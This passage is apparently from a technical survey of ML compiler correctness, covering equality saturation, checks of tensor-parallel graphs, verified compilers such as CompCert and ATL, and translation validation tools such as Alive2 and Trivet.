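*Matching* means looking for the left side of a rule. Rule M applies to two products with the same first input, and c4 and c5 contain such a pair. The optimizer creates c7 and c8 for the large product and adds its two halves to c4 and c5. Nothing is removed, so c4 still contains the original product c1 · c2 and Rule D still matches at c6, where the optimizer adds x(A + B) as a second version of the output. The e-graph now has 12 e-nodes and represents five versions of the program, because c4 and c5 each have two choices, which gives four versions, and x(A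 + B) is the fifth. The saving grows quickly with size, since ten independent places with two choices each give 1,024 programs but need only 20 e-nodes for the alternatives.

*Merging* joins two e-classes when a rule shows that they are equal. Suppose the program computes both xA + xB and x(A + B), and applies the function tanh to each. At the start, tanh(xA + xB) and tanh(x(A + B)) belong to different classes. Rule D shows that their inputs are equal, so the optimizer merges the inputs' classes. The two tanh nodes then have the same operator and input class, so the optimizer merges their classes too. This second merge follows from *congruence*, which means that equal inputs to the same function give equal outputs. It needs no rule about tanh and can set off further merges all the way to the end of the graph.

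The process reaches *saturation* when no rule adds anything new. Rule M prevents this, because it matches any two products that share x and creates another product that also shares x. Yang and colleagues note that N such products can produce about N² more in the first round and N⁴ in the second. Their optimizer, Tensat, therefore applies rules with several outputs in only one round by default. It stops altogether at 50,000 e-nodes or 15 rounds. Stopping early can miss a faster program, but it doesn't make any stored equality false.

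### Extracting a program

*Extraction* chooses one e-node from each e-class that the final program needs. Tensat measures how long each operator takes on the GPU and looks for the choice with the lowest total time. Suppose a small product takes 10 microseconds, the large product takes 14, an addition takes 1, and splitting the large product's result in half takes no time. Then the original program takes 21 microseconds, the version with one large product takes 15, and x(A + B) takes 10.

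A simple method picks the fastest version of each class separately, but this fails when classes share work. Suppose a program needs xA and xB as separate outputs. One large product computes both in 14 microseconds, while two small products take 10 each, or 20 in total. The simple method keeps the small products because it counts the large product's full 14 microseconds against each output. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this method left the running time of the language model BERT at 1.88 milliseconds and slowed the image model NasNet-A from 17.8 to 22.5 milliseconds.

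Tensat instead writes the choice as an integer program, an optimization problem with whole-number unknowns. Let xᵢ be 1 if the final program uses e-node i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the node's cost. The solver minimizes

Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ

subject to two conditions. It must choose exactly one e-node in the output class. For every chosen e-node, it must also choose at least one e-node in each input class. A shared product now counts only once, and the running times fell to 1.73 milliseconds for BERT and 16.6 for NasNet-A.

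The chosen nodes must also form a program that can run. Let p = xA and q = x · tanh(p), where all the matrices are square. Rule M applies, since both products start with x, and gives

P = x · join(A, tanh(p)), p = first(P), q = second(P)

These equations are true, but if extraction chooses first(P) to compute p, the program needs P to compute p and p to compute P. One can rule out such loops by giving every class a number and requiring each chosen node's class to have a higher number than the classes of its inputs, which is impossible around a loop. These extra conditions make the problem harder to solve. For BERT with two rounds of multiple-output rules, the solver found no valid program within an hour with the conditions, but finished in 510 seconds without them.

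Tensat therefore removes loops while the e-graph is growing. Before each round, it records which classes every e-node depends on, and it skips any match that would close a loop. Matches from the same round can still create a loop together, so after the round it searches for the remaining loops and excludes the newest node in each one from extraction.

In 2021, Yang and colleagues compared Tensat with TASO on seven models, using the same rules and an NVIDIA T4 GPU. Tensat's graphs ran up to 16% faster than TASO's, and its search was 48 times faster on average. For the recurrent network NasRNN, the search took 0.5 seconds instead of 177. Tensat's measurements did not perfectly predict how fast a graph would run, and for one model, SqueezeNet, a larger search led to a slower program. Researchers have since combined equality saturation with other search methods, or used it to test compilers by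 generating different graphs that should give the same output. Tensat uses egg, an open-source library for equality saturation. A newer engine, egglog, combines e-graphs with Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones.

### When the extracted program equals the input

Equality saturation is correct because all programs in an e-class return the same value for every input. This holds trivially at the start because each class represents only one expression. Applying a sound rule adds an expression equal to one already in the class, and a merge joins two classes whose members are equal by a rule or by congruence. By induction, the property holds after any number of steps, so every program extracted from the output class equals the original.

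This argument assumes that every rule is sound, including its precondition, that the matching, merging and extraction code is correct, and that every operator is a function of its inputs. Congruence fails without the last assumption. For instance, two calls to a random-number generator look the same but return different numbers.

The kind of equality used must also be transitive, so that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. "Within 0.001" isn't transitive, because a thousand steps of 0.001 can add up to a difference of 1. Equality over the real numbers is, so it suits e-graphs, but the proof then doesn't cover rounding.

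A single false rule can do far more damage in an e-graph than in an ordinary compiler. Suppose someone adds a rule that converting a number to an integer and back changes nothing, much like the faulty simplification that XLA applied to 1.75. The conversion really gives 1, so the e-graph merges the classes of 1 and 1.75. If it also contains the relevant arithmetic, congruence then spreads the error:

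- Subtracting 1 from both gives 0 = 0.75.
- Dividing by 0.75 gives 0 = 1.
- For any tensor t, t = t · 1 = t · 0 = 0.

Every tensor now equals zero. An optimizer would probably choose the zeros, because they take the least computation. A tool that uses the e-graph to compare programs would declare any two equal. Tensat took its rules from TASO, which had checked the underlying axioms only on small tensors, so nobody had fully established that the rules were correct.

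### A proof that a small checker can replay

The second premise concerns thousands of lines of code, but an e-graph can produce evidence that lets us leave most of them out of the trusted computing base. It records the reason for every merge, which is either congruence or a rule together with the values of its variables. To explain why two expressions are equal, the software finds a chain of recorded merges that connects them. For each congruence in the chain, it adds the proof that the inputs are equal.

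Suppose an optimizer receives tanh(first(P) + second(P)), with P = x · join(A, B), and returns tanh(x(A + B)). The proof has three steps:

1. Apply M backwards to first(P): tanh(xA + second(P)).
2. Apply M backwards to second(P): tanh(xA + xB).
3. Apply D inside tanh: tanh(x(A + B)).

A checker starts with the original program. At each step of the proof, it confirms that the named rule matches at the named place and that the rule's precondition holds, then makes the replacement. It accepts the proof if the program after the last step is the optimizer's output. The checker doesn't need an e-graph, a search or a cost model, and a bug in any of these can at worst produce a proof that the checker rejects.

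The rules must still be trusted, because a proof that uses a false rule will still pass replay. Accepting only rules that a tool such as TensorRight has proved for all shapes would close this gap. Combining proof replay with proved rules would be a form of translation validation for graph rewriting. It would establish claim C2, in real arithmetic, for every change the compiler makes through those rules.

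### Dividing a model between two chips

To compare two existing graphs, one puts both into the same e-graph, marks which inputs correspond, and applies the rules. If the two outputs end up in the same class, the graphs are equal. If they don't, either the graphs differ or the rules were insufficient to prove them equal.

The main application so far is to models too large for one chip. With tensor parallelism, several chips share a single operation. For example, if x = [1, 2, 3, 4] and W is a single column with entries 1, 0, 2, 1, then xW = 1 + 0 + 6 + 4 = 11. Chip 0 stores the first half of x and of W and computes 1 + 0 = 1. Chip 1 stores the other halves and computes 6 + 4 = 10. An operation called all-reduce then adds the partial results and gives both chips the total, 11.

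If the developer forgets the all-reduce, the chips continue with 1 and 10. If a later part of the program repeats the all-reduce, both continue with 22. The result has the right shape in each case, so nothing crashes. When a model runs on several GPUs, the chain of claims for one GPU must therefore also include the claim that the combined behaviour of the chips' graphs is a behaviour of the original graph.

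*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) examined the code changes and bug reports of three distributed training systems and found 26 bugs specific to parallelization in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Of these 79 bugs, 53 involved wrongly divided or transformed operators, 26 involved communication between chips and 9 involved scheduling, with some bugs in more than one category. Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. In a Megatron-LM example from *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the program looked up the wrong word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) whenever tensor parallelism was on. The training loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to deviate by 3%.

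### Three ways to check the division

TrainVerify requires every tensor t in the original graph to satisfy

t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x) for every input x

where t₁ to tₙ are the corresponding pieces on the chips. Depending on how the developer divided the tensor, ⊕ means adding the pieces, joining them, or recognising that they are identical copies. The tool turns both graphs into formulas over the real numbers and gives them to an SMT solver. To keep the formulas manageable, it proves the graph in stages and shrinks the tensors, relying on an argument that the result extends to the full size. It covers a complete training step, including the calculation of gradients and the update of the weights.

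*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, which uses egglog. Scalify treats the pieces on all the chips as one divided tensor and derives facts about how that tensor relates to the original. In the two-chip example, it starts from the fact that x and W are divided along the axis the product sums over. It applies one rule to derive that the chips hold partial sums of xW, and another to derive that each chip has a full copy of xW after the all-reduce. If the all-reduce is missing and the next operator adds a complete tensor to the partial sums, no rule applies. Scalify reports the first operator whose inputs it could verify but whose output it could not, and its line of source code.

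Layout changes are harder. A table with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) can become a three-row table in two ways. Reshaping keeps the reading order and gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), while transposing gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). The results have the same shape but different contents, and Amazon's software had a bug of this kind in its attention code. Scalify names each axis and tracks the names as operators merge, split and reorder the axes. It then looks for a rearrangement that makes both versions agree, and checks whether the program performs it. This works for reshapes that merge or split whole axes, which Zulkifli and colleagues consider the usual case in production software.

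Entangle takes a different approach. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Entangle*, ask whether one can reconstruct the original model's outputs from those of the divided model. Suppose the original computes C = AB and then F = C − E. Two GPUs compute partial results C₁ and C₂. A communication step adds them and gives each GPU half of the total, D₁ or D₂. Each GPU then subtracts its half of E, which leaves F₁ and F₂. Entangle goes through the original one operator at a time and finds

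C = C₁ + C₂ = join(D₁, D₂)

F = join(D₁, D₂) − join(E₁, E₂) = join(F₁, F₂)

It allows only rearrangements and sums across GPUs in the final formula. Without this restriction, a program that just returned its inputs would pass, because everything else can be computed from them. The restriction also exposes a bug at ByteDance, where developers forgot to divide an extra loss term by the number of GPUs, T. The term was T times too large, and no rearrangement or sum can turn it back into the original.

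Users still have to read the formula that Entangle returns, because if a model's final all-reduce is missing, the formula y = y₁ + y₂ still satisfies the definition. The program is then correct only if whatever receives its outputs adds them up.

| Tool | What it checks | Models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | a full training step | Llama 3 up to 405 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 up to 671 billion | minutes to half a day |
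| Scalify | the graph for generating answers | Llama 3.1 up to 405 billion parameters, Mixtral up to 8×22B | 48 seconds to 3 minutes |
| Entangle | a divided graph against the original | GPT, Qwen2, Llama 3 | 10 to 245 seconds |

Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days for the largest Llama model, but Lu and colleagues report a maximum of half a day. Scalify is clearly faster, but its task is easier because the graphs in its tests contain no gradients or weight updates. It is fast because it analyses repeated layers only once and does not examine each chip separately, so the time stays constant as the number of chips or the size of the tensors grows. An attempt to put the whole 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one e-graph ran out of resources.

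Scalify detected 17 of 19 historical bugs that the team recreated in Amazon's software. In eight of the 19, an all-reduce was missing or redundant, and in four others the program formed the wrong groups of chips for an operation. The two bugs it missed arose outside the part of the program that becomes a graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's libraries, including two that involved the order of operations or of precision changes.

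All three tools can reject a correct program. Entangle, for instance, assumes that both versions perform their operations in the same order and with the same optimizations, although Wang and colleagues encountered no false alarms. Accepting an incorrect program is the more serious risk. Zulkifli and colleagues call Scalify sound, but its soundness depends on 25 general rules that they wrote by hand. These rules and the code for the operators take up about 6,500 lines. The tools also assume that the single-device version is correct.

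### Comparing independent implementations

Handwritten rules work well for parallelization because developers divide tensors in a limited number of ways. They are less practical when two teams have written the same model independently. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use as a reference, with their faster versions in vLLM, a program for serving language models. The paper's tool, Emerge, finds the rules it needs during the check.

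Emerge runs both versions on the same input and stores the resulting values in the e-graph. If two classes have nearly equal values, it looks for a general rule that would explain the match. In GPT-2, for example, the two libraries store a weight matrix in transposed form and use different operators for the same calculation. From this, Emerge proposes

linear(a, transpose(c), b) = addmm(b, a, c)

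where both sides multiply a by c and add b. It uses an SMT solver to prove rules about simple arithmetic or the arrangement of tensors. For rules about fused kernels and other complicated operators, it only tests random inputs.

Emerge matched the outputs of both versions for five models, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. The five checks used 86 rules, counting repeats. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22, which include the rules for attention, had only passed tests. A chain of equalities that uses a rule that was only tested is not a proof, although Zhan and colleagues describe the result as full functional equivalence. They acknowledge that a false merge is possible but saw none in their experiments.

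The tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new issues, all of which developers have confirmed. In one, a GPT-2 setting that controls the scaling of attention had no effect when the user selected certain fast attention kernels. In another, vLLM lacked a scaling step that the first Qwen model needs for long texts. Two of the three missed bugs were in branches that the test inputs did not reach, and the third depended on weight loading, which the captured graph doesn't include.

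### Comparing runs instead of graphs

TTrace compares numerical results instead of proving equality. It runs one training step on a single device and one on several, with the same weights and data, then reassembles the divided tensors and compares them with the single-device tensors at every stage. Jiang and colleagues considered an SMT solver but decided against it because they think it is infeasible to trace complex distributed programs with custom GPU kernels into formulas, and because solvers can take far too long on nonlinear arithmetic.

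The difficulty is deciding how large a difference rounding can explain. TTrace runs the single-device version twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The differences between the two runs show how much the model amplifies such errors at each stage, and TTrace uses them to set its limits. To locate a bug, it gives each part of both versions the same fresh input, so that an error in one part can't spread to the next. TTrace found 11 known and 3 new bugs in Megatron-LM. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a related check into a training system, with a validation mode that follows the layout of each tensor and a separate comparison of gradients.

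TTrace measures the difference between two tensors A and B as ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This can hide a local error. If a tensor has a million equal entries and a bug sets one of them to zero, the measured difference is 0.1%. A single rounding in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for training, can change a number by up to 0.39%, so a limit of 0.39% would let the bug pass. A graph proof would detect the wrong entry if the error appeared in the graph.

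In Zhan and colleagues' test on 13 known bugs, Emerge found 10 and TTrace found 7, although TTrace's developers had designed it for distributed training, not for comparing independent implementations. TTrace has the advantage of running the real program, so, like Axon's tests on the chip, it can also catch faults below the graph, including those in the communication software.

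## Proving a whole compiler correct, or checking each of its outputs

Proofs about computation graphs do not cover the loops, memory addresses and instructions that a compiler generates for each operator. Researchers can extend a guarantee to that code by verifying the compiler once or by validating each of its outputs. Both methods are much more advanced for ordinary languages such as C than for tensor programs.

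### One proof for every program

A toy compiler shows how a finite proof can cover infinitely many programs. Its source language has only whole numbers and additions. The target is a machine with a stack of numbers and two instructions: "push n" puts n on top of the stack, and "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler has two rules:

compile(n) = push n

compile(a + b) = compile(a), then compile(b), then add

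For 2 + (3 + 4), the compiler produces `push 2`, `push 3`, `push 4`, `add`, `add`. The three pushes put 2, 3 and 4 on the stack. The first `add` replaces 3 and 4 with 7, and the second replaces 2 and 7 with 9.

The compiler is correct if running compile(e) on any stack puts the value of e on top and leaves the rest unchanged. This holds for a single number. If it holds for a and b, it also holds for a + b, because the code for a puts a's value on the stack, the code for b puts b's value above it, and "add" replaces the two with their sum. Every expression consists of numbers joined by finitely many additions, so by induction the compiler is correct for all expressions.

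This argument relies on a semantics for each language, which is an exact definition of what every expression or instruction does. For languages with loops and memory, a semantics usually describes a run as a sequence of states. The proof then uses a simulation relation, which pairs states of the source program with states of the target. It might require, for example, that the memory cell chosen for the variable x always contains x's current value. The proof has to establish three facts:

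- The two programs start in related states.
- Whenever s and t are related and the source steps from s to s′, the target can get from t to a state t′ related to s′ in one or more steps.
- If related states are final, both programs return the same result.

The target can therefore reproduce every error-free run of the source. Semantic preservation also requires the target to have no other behaviours. A deterministic target meets this requirement automatically, because it has only one behaviour per input and the simulation has already matched that behaviour to one of the source's.

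Compiler writers divide the work into passes, with an intermediate language between passes, and prove a simulation for each pass. The proofs combine because inclusion is transitive. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Rocq, follows this plan from C to assembly. Other projects can also reuse a finished chain of proofs. *Pleasant Imperative Program Proofs with GallinaC* (2025) describes an unfinished project to connect a new language to Cminor, one of CompCert's intermediate languages, so that CompCert's proofs cover the translation from Cminor to assembly.

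The other main precedent is CakeML, a verified compiler for much of the functional language Standard ML. *COGENT* (2016) calls it the state of the art for a full-featured functional language. CakeML's proof goes down to machine code. Its developers also ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so their theorem covers the compiler's executable as well as its source.

### What random testing found in CompCert

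In 2011, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some program. In CompCert, one of the bugs affected a function that returns the value of

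−1 <= (1 && x)

In C, 1 && x is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, so the comparison with −1 is true and the function should return 1. CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, which turned −1 into the 32-bit number 4,294,967,295, so the function returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Leroy later extended the proof to cover these conversions.

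Two other bugs involved an instruction that reserves memory on PowerPC processors. CompCert generated the offset −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a value below −32,768. The proof was valid for CompCert's model of PowerPC, but the model left out this limit. The assembler rejected the code, so no wrong program resulted.

The team spent about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of the compiler and found none, although they had found such bugs in the middle of every other compiler they tested. Testing can't confirm a proof, but this is good evidence that the proof eliminated the errors it was meant to. The remaining faults were in unproved code and in an incomplete description of the hardware, and a verified tensor compiler would have the same two weak points.

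### A verified compiler for tensor programs

The closest counterpart to CompCert for tensor programs is ATL, a small functional language with its own compiler. Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites*, proved its optimisations correct. Two years later, in *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), they added a proof of the translation to C. An ATL program describes each entry of a tensor by a formula. If gen[i < n] e stands for the tensor whose entry at position i is e, the product of two matrices A and B is

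gen[i < N] gen[j < M] sum[k < K] A[i, k] · B[k, j]

This formula doesn't specify the order in which a computer should calculate the entries. Choosing that order is called scheduling, and the choice largely determines the program's speed. In Halide, a language that Adobe Photoshop and YouTube use for image processing, programmers write scheduling commands that the compiler follows during translation. Liu (2026), in *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization*, points out that the intermediate results of these commands often can't be written as Halide programs, which makes them hard to inspect or reason about. In ATL, the programmer instead rewrites the program into another ATL program, and each rewrite is a theorem in Rocq.

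One of these theorems removes intermediate tensors:

(gen[i < n] e)[k] = e with k in place of i, if 0 ≤ k < n

The proof works because Rocq represents the tensor as the list of values that e takes for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1, so entry k is the value of e at k. The precondition is necessary because ATL defines a read outside the tensor as zero, while e may be nonzero at that k.

Consider a program that first stores the values f(0), …, f(n − 1) in a buffer and then adds neighbouring entries:

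gen[i < n] (⟦1 ≤ i⟧ · buf[i − 1] + buf[i])

The guard ⟦1 ≤ i⟧ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the program ignores the missing neighbour of the first entry. If f has the values 3, 4, 5, the output is 3, 7, 9. Replacing buf with its definition and applying the theorem to both reads gives

gen[i < n] (⟦1 ≤ i⟧ · f(i − 1) + f(i))

and the program no longer needs the buffer. For the read at i − 1, someone has to prove that i − 1 is at least 0, which is false for i = 0. But when i = 0 the guard turns the whole term into zero whatever the term contains, so the proof may assume 1 ≤ i inside it. Liu's framework collects such facts automatically as it descends into the program, and the programmer writes a script of about five short lines.

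Tiling, which splits a computation into blocks that fit into fast memory, is harder because it changes the order of computation but should leave the layout of the result alone. Suppose a program computes a 4 × 4 matrix in 2 × 2 tiles. If the compiler stores results in the order it computes them, the entry in row 0 and column 2 comes fifth and ends up at position 4 in memory, where row 1 should begin. ATL therefore has reshape operators, which control the storage order separately. They enter a program in combinations that cancel out, such as

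v = truncate n (flatten (split k v))

If v has five entries and k = 2, split produces three pairs, filling the last place with a zero. Flatten joins the pairs into a list of six, and truncate removes the zero. The programmer then expands split into loops and simplifies them, and the compiler uses the remaining operators to work out where each value belongs.

The compiler turns every gen into a loop and every sum into a loop that adds to its output. The target language is a small subset of C with loops, conditions, assignments and memory allocation. The correctness theorem is roughly that if an ATL program evaluates to a tensor t, the generated code adds the entries of t to the output memory at the addresses given by the reshape operators, and changes nothing else. The theorem assumes that enough memory is allocated and that the addresses are valid. A separate procedure proves that every read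 stays within bounds, because ATL defines an out-of-bounds read as zero and C doesn't.

While working on this proof, Liu and colleagues found that the algorithm they had published in 2022 was wrong for some programs with truncation. The scheduling rewrites cut off only padding, but the language did not enforce this. Their new type system tracks which entries are padding, and the compiler's guarantee now applies to programs that pass this check. The faulty algorithm had already passed peer review and the team's own experiments, which is a good argument for proving compilers correct.

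The generated code ran about as fast as Halide's on common programs such as matrix multiplication and image blurring. *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to tensors stored in formats that omit most of their zeros.

ATL is far from replacing torch.compile. It compiles individual computations that a programmer has scheduled by hand, not whole models. Its output is C, not GPU code, although Liu's thesis also proves properties of CuTe, NVIDIA's notation for arranging tensors in GPU memory. The semantics of both ATL and its version of C use real numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover rounding. The proof also can't simply be combined with CompCert's, because CompCert's C rounds floating-point results and the two proofs therefore define C differently.

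### Gradients need a different theorem

Training uses automatic differentiation, which takes the program that computes a model's loss, a number measuring its error, and generates a second program that computes the gradient of that loss. The correctness theorem for this translation has to state that the second program computes the derivative of the first. Semantic preservation is the wrong standard here because the two programs are supposed to return different things.

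For example, suppose a model computes y = xw and the loss is L = y². The derivative of L with respect to the weight w is 2yx, which is 36 for x = 3 and w = 2. If the generated program omitted the factor 2, it would return 18. The mistake would be hard to notice because the model's outputs would still be correct and training would behave as if the learning rate had been halved.

Functions with corners complicate the theorem. The common function relu(x) returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has no derivative at 0, and PyTorch uses 0 there. The expression relu(x) − relu(−x) always equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but differentiating it piece by piece gives 0 + 0 = 0 at x = 0. A correctness theorem must exclude such points or define what the program should return there. In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill completed such a proof for a working system, Certigrad.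 They used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the gradients Certigrad computes from random samples are correct on average, assuming exact real arithmetic.

A proof about PyTorch's compiler would also need a formal definition of PyTorch's graphs. TorchLean, from 2026, is a starting point. It defines PyTorch-style networks and their computation graphs in Lean and includes an explicit model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which ATL lacks. It doesn't prove anything about TorchDynamo or TorchInductor, and someone would still have to show that PyTorch's operators behave as TorchLean defines them.

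### Validating the output of LLVM

Translation validation avoids having to prove the compiler correct. The most mature tool is Alive2, which LLVM's developers use widely to check optimisations before accepting them. It takes a function in LLVM's intermediate language before and after a transformation and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the transformed version does something the original doesn't allow.

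Undefined behaviour affects what the first version, the source, allows. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition that Alive2 uses. If the source performs an operation such as division by zero, the target may do anything. If the source returns "poison", LLVM's marker for an invalid result such as that of a forbidden overflow, the target may return any value but must not cause the more serious kind of undefined behaviour, such as division by zero. In all other cases, the target must return the same value as the source. An optimiser may therefore replace x + 1 > x with "true" if the program forbids overflow. When x is 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer, ordinary wrap-around would give −128 > 127, which is false, but the source's result is poison, so the target may return "true".

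Alive2 proves a transformation only for fixed integer sizes, such as 32 bits, and checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. Its solver can also time out on complicated arithmetic. In *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (Wang and Xie, 2024), Alive2 could not handle 12 of 19 modules from designs for a deep-learning accelerator. Wang and Xie trained language models to predict whether such transformations were correct, and the best model was right in up to 88% of test cases. One prediction led them to a real discrepancy between two designs, but a prediction can't be used as a step in a proof.

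Liao and colleagues use a language model without anyone having to trust it. Their tool, Trivet, states the correctness claim as a Lean theorem and splits the proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour could arise. It proves the routine cases itself and gives the rest to GPT-5.5. In parallel, it prompts the model for a counterexample. Lean then checks every proof. Trivet also confirms that the proof has no unfinished steps or extra axioms and that the model hasn't changed the theorem.

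In one test, the source program divides n by a, rounds down, and counts how often it can subtract b from the result x. The optimised program returns ⌊n / (ab)⌋ directly. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source starts with x = 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and ⌊100 / 12⌋ is also 8. If q is the number of subtractions so far, the proof uses the fact that

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (ab)⌋

holds throughout the loop. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one. At the end x is smaller than b, so q is the answer. This covers any number of iterations, whereas Alive2 would have to unroll the loop.

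| Transformations | Cases | Trivet | Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, fixed integer size | 30 | 30 proved | 20 proved |
| Correct, any integer size | 30 | 30 proved | not supported |
| Wrong, fixed integer size | 30 | 30 refuted | 29 refuted |
| Wrong, any integer size | 30 | 30 refuted | not supported |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 | 14 proved | checks limited iterations |
| Wrong, with a loop | 14 | 13 refuted | checks limited iterations |

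The 20 out of 30 understates how well Alive2 does in ordinary use, because Liao and colleagues chose half the cases from transformations that it couldn't settle in ten seconds. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second on each, while Trivet took about eight minutes on average. Trivet does better on difficult arithmetic. For 32-bit integers, it proved in under six minutes that dividing x by y, rounding down and multiplying by y never gives more than x, while Alive2 still had no answer after two hours.

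Trivet supports only integer instructions and very simple loops. It doesn't handle memory access, floating-point arithmetic or more complex loops, which make up most of a GPU kernel. Both tools also compare two programs in LLVM's intermediate language, so they don't cover the final step from that language to PTX.

### Validating tensor compilers and accelerator code

In 2022, Seongwon Bang and colleagues built a validator for transformations of tensor programs in MLIR, a framework for intermediate languages that many machine-learning compilers rely on. The validator starts with a rough description of floating-point operations and sums that allows more results than the real operations do. If a solver can prove the transformation correct under this description, the proof also holds for the real operations. If not, the validator makes the description more precise and tries again. After the team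 split the work into parts, the validator verified high-level transformations of three small models, SqueezeNet, MobileNet and a text classifier. It also revealed places where MLIR's implementation disagreed with its specification.

Many accelerators have commands for whole operations, such as a complete layer of a neural network. A compiler for such a chip replaces part of the tensor program with a few commands that configure the chip and start the operation. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called Bolt to verify these replacements. On FlexASR, an accelerator for speech recognition, the commands for a linear layer appear to have almost no loops, but a formal model of the hardware shows 28 loops nested up to seven deep. The chip also splits, rearranges and copies the data in its memory.

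Bolt needs a person's help with two tasks. The user first rewrites the tensor program until its loops match the ones that do arithmetic on the chip. For the linear layer this took 29 rewrites. The user then states which tensor entry corresponds to which memory cell at each stage. In a simplified form, such a statement might be

for every i already processed: T[i] = memory[start + i]

Bolt combines both programs into one that runs them side by side, and an SMT solver checks that each iteration preserves these statements. Without the statements, a standard automatic verifier failed to finish even the smallest example in a day.

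The solver can't handle products of unknown sizes well, so Bolt sets each size to a specific number, and each proof applies only to those sizes. At the real hardware's sizes, Bolt verified three pooling operations in five to seven minutes each and a convolution that adds to earlier results in 5.7 hours. The linear layer exceeded the six-hour limit at full size, so Bolt verified it only for a smaller version of the chip. An ordinary convolution also passed only in a scaled-down version. A scaled-down proof keeps the structure of the loops, but it could miss errors that occur only at larger sizes, such as Google's scatter bug, which required an array of more than 256 entries.

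All these proofs concern a published model of the accelerator's commands, and Gaonkar and colleagues know of only three open-source machine-learning accelerators with such a model. Other projects verify different parts of the compilation process. Melchert and colleagues validate each step of their own compiler for a family of reconfigurable chips, and Clément and Cohen check Halide's translations using annotations from the compiler.

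### Which approach suits a compiler that changes every week

A verified compiler requires most of its effort in advance. Liao and colleagues note that proofs in such projects often need ten times as much code as the software itself. Validation takes less work to start because the validator treats the compiler as a black box. Some of the work comes later, falling on users in Bolt's case and taking computing time in Trivet's. Trivet takes eleven minutes on average to check one transformation in correct loop-free cases. That is acceptable before developers merge a new optimisation, but far too slow inside torch.compile, which generates code while a model is running.

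The approaches also differ in coverage. The theorem about ATL applies to every well-typed program and every tensor size, while most validators check one pair of programs at a time. Trivet's proofs for any integer size fall in between. Like Arora and colleagues' proofs for XLA's rewrites, they establish a general rule but don't show that the compiler's C++ implements it correctly. One advantage of validation is that it doesn't need the compiler's source. Researchers have used it, for example, to check the machine code of the operating-system kernel seL4 against its C source.

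Maintenance is probably the decisive problem for machine learning. Wang and Xie point out that every revision of a verified compiler requires new proofs. *TorchProbe* (2023) raises the same objection for deep-learning compilers, because their languages are still changing quickly. A validator does not need updating when the optimiser changes, only when the meaning of the source or target language does. However, if a new optimisation is too complicated for the validator, it will reject correct code.

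Developers can reduce this burden by proving only selected parts of the compiler correct. *Nice to Meet You* (Peng, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) does this for the analyses LLVM uses to justify optimisations. Such an analysis might establish that the last bit of a number is always 0, and a wrong conclusion can cause a miscompilation, as has happened in both LLVM and GCC. The paper's tool generates analysis functions from formal definitions of the instructions and uses a solver to prove each one correct. It covered 39 instructions, and some of its functions were more precise than those LLVM's developers had refined over 20 years. When an instruction changes, developers can rerun the tool instead of repairing a proof by hand.

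If a compiler has a bug, its correctness proof can't be completed, so developers find the error before users receive the compiler, as happened with ATL's truncation. A validator instead finds errors during compilation. The system can then refuse to run the program or fall back on a slower version, which also needs validation. If the solver runs out of time, nobody knows whether the code is wrong. Operators of a service that must stay online will be under pressure to run it anyway, and the guarantee is lost if they do.

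The two methods work well together. CompCert lets an unproved program assign variables to processor registers, which is a difficult search problem, and then uses a proved checker to accept or reject the result. *COGENT* likewise combines general theorems about its language with validation of each compiled program. Combining an unproved search with a proved checker seems the most promising approach for tensor compilers, because the search for fast code changes constantly while the definition of a correct result changes slowly.

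### Who compiled the proof checker?

Both approaches leave the specifications, the proof checker, and the software that compiled the checker in the trusted computing base. Specifications can be faulty, as with CompCert's missing 16-bit limit. Rocq is written in OCaml, so its users rely on the unverified OCaml compiler, which CompCert's developers also use to build CompCert from its proved source.

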